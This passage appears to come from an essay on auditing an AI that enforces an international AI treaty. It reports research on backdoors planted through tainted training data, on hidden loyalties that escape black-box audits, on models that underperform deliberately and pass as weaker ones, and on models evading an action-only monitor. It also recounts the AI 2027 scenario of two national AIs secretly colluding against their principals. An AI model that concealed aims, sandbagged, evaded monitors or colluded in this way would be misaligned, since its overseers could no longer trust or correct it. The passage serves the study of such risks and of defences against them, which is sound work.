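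A might not need to contribute much data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 tainted documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion weights and had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a loyalty that involves judgement would probably need more examples.

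### What auditors have found

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim planted in an AI model. Its researchers trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the programs that score AI answers during training. One supposed flaw was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit such flaws for higher scores and to conceal this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without being told what to look for.

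| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | All found the planted aim |
| One | Questions and answers only | Did not find it |

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The experiment suggests that access matters a lot, but four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill. The fourth team lacked the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. This aim was probably easier to find than one planted by a government, because the training documents described it openly.

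Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. One agent working alone found the aim in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Results from AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models released in 2026, are somewhat encouraging for outside auditors. Each model has a hidden behaviour that it does not admit to when asked, and some have secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI auditor did best with tools that only questioned the models from outside. But the behaviours were harder to find when the trainers had taught them through examples instead of documents, and harder still after extra training against confessing. A government could use both training methods to hide a loyalty.

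*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes the first test models built to have narrow secret loyalties. The researchers mixed tainted examples into harmless training data at rates of one in 8, one in 16 and one in 32. The loyalties went undetected in black-box audits, where the auditor could only question the model. The researchers also tried monitoring the training data at the same three rates, but treaty members could not do this without access to the data.

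A disloyal enforcement AI would mostly show its disloyalty by missing violations, which an honest one might also miss. The UK AI Security Institute studied a similar problem in December 2025. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform deliberately under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell these from the honest models. Questioning the models from outside failed because the underperforming ones convincingly imitated weaker models. A little further training could bring out their full abilities, but member states cannot retrain a model they can only question.

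Hidden loyalties may be getting harder to detect. In *AI 2027*, the Americans regain control by returning to an AI that reasons in readable English, which also makes such loyalties harder to disguise. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the leading models can now do more difficult work without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. In one set of tests, the institute told models to break out of weakly secured simulated environments, and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

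If B to E can only send questions to an AI in A's data centre, a clean audit should reassure them very little. They also need the weights and the training data, but sending the weights to every member would create five copies that a government could misuse or have stolen. A safer arrangement would let foreign auditors examine the weights at a guarded site, using machines that they bring themselves and leave there.

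They would also have to confirm that A was running the model they had examined. They could calculate a hash of the examined model, a short fingerprint of the weights that changes if anyone alters a single number. But they would have to rely on A's machine to report the hash of the model it was running, and the attacks on secure enclaves in 2025 showed that someone with physical access could forge such reports.

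### When the better forecaster gains influence

An AI can come to favour one member even if nobody tampers with it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) examined how an AI should serve several owners who want different things and disagree about the facts. They looked for efficient policies, meaning that no change could make one owner better off without making another worse off, as each owner judges by its own beliefs.

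If the owners have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that an efficient AI can give each owner's interests a fixed weight. Critch and Russell proved that when the owners' beliefs differ, the AI must instead multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability, under that owner's beliefs, of what the AI has since observed.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks the probability that inspectors will discover a hidden data centre this year is 0.9, and B thinks it is 0.3. The inspectors discover one. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.60, gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. If the same thing happens the next year with the same estimates, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After a third such year, they are about 0.96 and 0.04.

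Critch and Russell use a cake to explain why B might agree to this. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If their robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, both expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gives their interests equal, fixed weights always cuts the cake in half, which is worth only 20 to each. No other fixed weights can give both of them 27.

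Fixed weights therefore seem to leave each of them 7 worse off, but Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If the cake really is red nine times out of ten, Alice's expectation of 27 is right, but Bob's true expectation is only 3. The winner gets 30 and the loser nothing, whereas half a cake each is worth 40 in total. If a unit is worth the same to both, the bet makes them worse off as a pair whatever the colour.

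The stronger argument for shifting weights is that they might persuade a confident state to join. Such a state might accept equal weights at the start if it expected to gain influence later by forecasting better than the other state. Critch and Russell worry that two nations will race to build separate AIs if they cannot agree on what a shared one should do.

If B knowingly agreed to the rule, the resulting shift would not count as capture. But A probably has more satellites, spies and AI engineers, and will usually make better forecasts. If B recognises this, it should move its estimates closer to A's, and the weights will then change little. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Under their rule, B would lose influence mainly if it trusted its own judgement too much.

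A could also rig the result by building a decoy data centre for the inspectors to find, or by altering the readings from sensors on its territory. That would be capture, because B agreed to reward accurate forecasts, not A's ability to make them come true. Critch and Russell leave it to future work to model owners who keep some control over the system after its creation. They also note that the arrangement depends on the owners upholding the contract once their bets have been settled. With a weight of 0.04, B would have little reason to uphold it.

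Fixed weights would have very little downside for a detector that only checks whether someone has broken a rule, since it does not have to trade one member's interests against another's. The problem is more serious for an AI with as much discretion as Consensus-1. Its owners could set a minimum weight for each member, or settle their disagreements about the future with money.

### Open training and separate audits

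The members could train the AI together and keep a full record of the data, code and updates. *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes a similar approach to AI development in general. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses published training activity in an interview from the same month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that complete openness would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But companies would lose their trade secrets and the United States would lose its lead, so governments may be more likely to settle for outside audits.

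That cost would be lower for a small detector, which nobody needs to sell. If training it takes 10²¹ operations, 100 H100 chips can do the work in about seven hours, and every member can afford to repeat it from the records. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the members would need to use identical equipment or compare how the resulting models behaved. Repeating the training should expose an unrecorded change to the code or the weights, but not tainted data that all the members had approved, because every member would reproduce the same hidden loyalty. The records might still help them trace the data to whoever supplied it.

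*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan has no decision procedures. The same gap would be a problem for an enforcement AI. If the records showed that A had supplied tainted data, the members would have to decide whether to switch the AI off while they retrained it. A might want it switched off, so the members should agree in advance on a procedure for making that decision and on a substitute system.

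Separate audits would give the members several chances to find a flaw. If four teams work independently and each has a 40 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. But if A has trained the AI to withstand the methods that all the teams use, all four may fail. The teams could keep some of their methods secret from A, but B could then claim to have found a hidden loyalty just to block the system, and nobody could check. The charter could require B to show the others an input that makes the AI misbehave.

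### Several national AIs that must agree

Each member could also build its own AI and run it on its own territory. The council would treat a data centre as suspicious only if enough of the national AIs flagged it. As with chip parts from rival blocs, a flaw in one AI would help A only if others had it too. If A seized its own AI, the other four would keep working.

The number that must agree matters a great deal. Suppose each honest AI detects 90 percent of violations, while those of A and its ally never report A:

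| National AIs that must agree | Chance of flagging A's run if A has no ally | Chance if A has one ally | Can A and its ally frame E by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.6% | 97.2% | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 94.8% | 72.9% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 65.6% | 0% | No |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% | No |

As the earlier voting formula implies, only three works against A and one ally, and no number works against A and two.

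The percentages assume that the honest AIs make mistakes independently. They are too optimistic if several members start from the same published model, or if A puts tainted documents on the public internet and all five AIs learn from them. To avoid this, members would need to use different models and data, which would cost more and might leave the poorer members with weak detectors.

Kokotajlo's plan also has independently trained AIs monitor one another. In *AI 2027*, however, the two national AIs secretly strike a bargain at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. The members could reduce that risk by using small, specialised detectors that cannot exchange messages and can report only a verdict and its evidence, leaving the detectors little ability to bargain.

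All five would still depend on measurements from A's territory. If A sends false power readings to hide a violation, even five honest AIs will all fail to detect it. The members therefore need some evidence that A cannot alter, such as satellite images of heat from its data centres or chip sales reported by the manufacturer in C.
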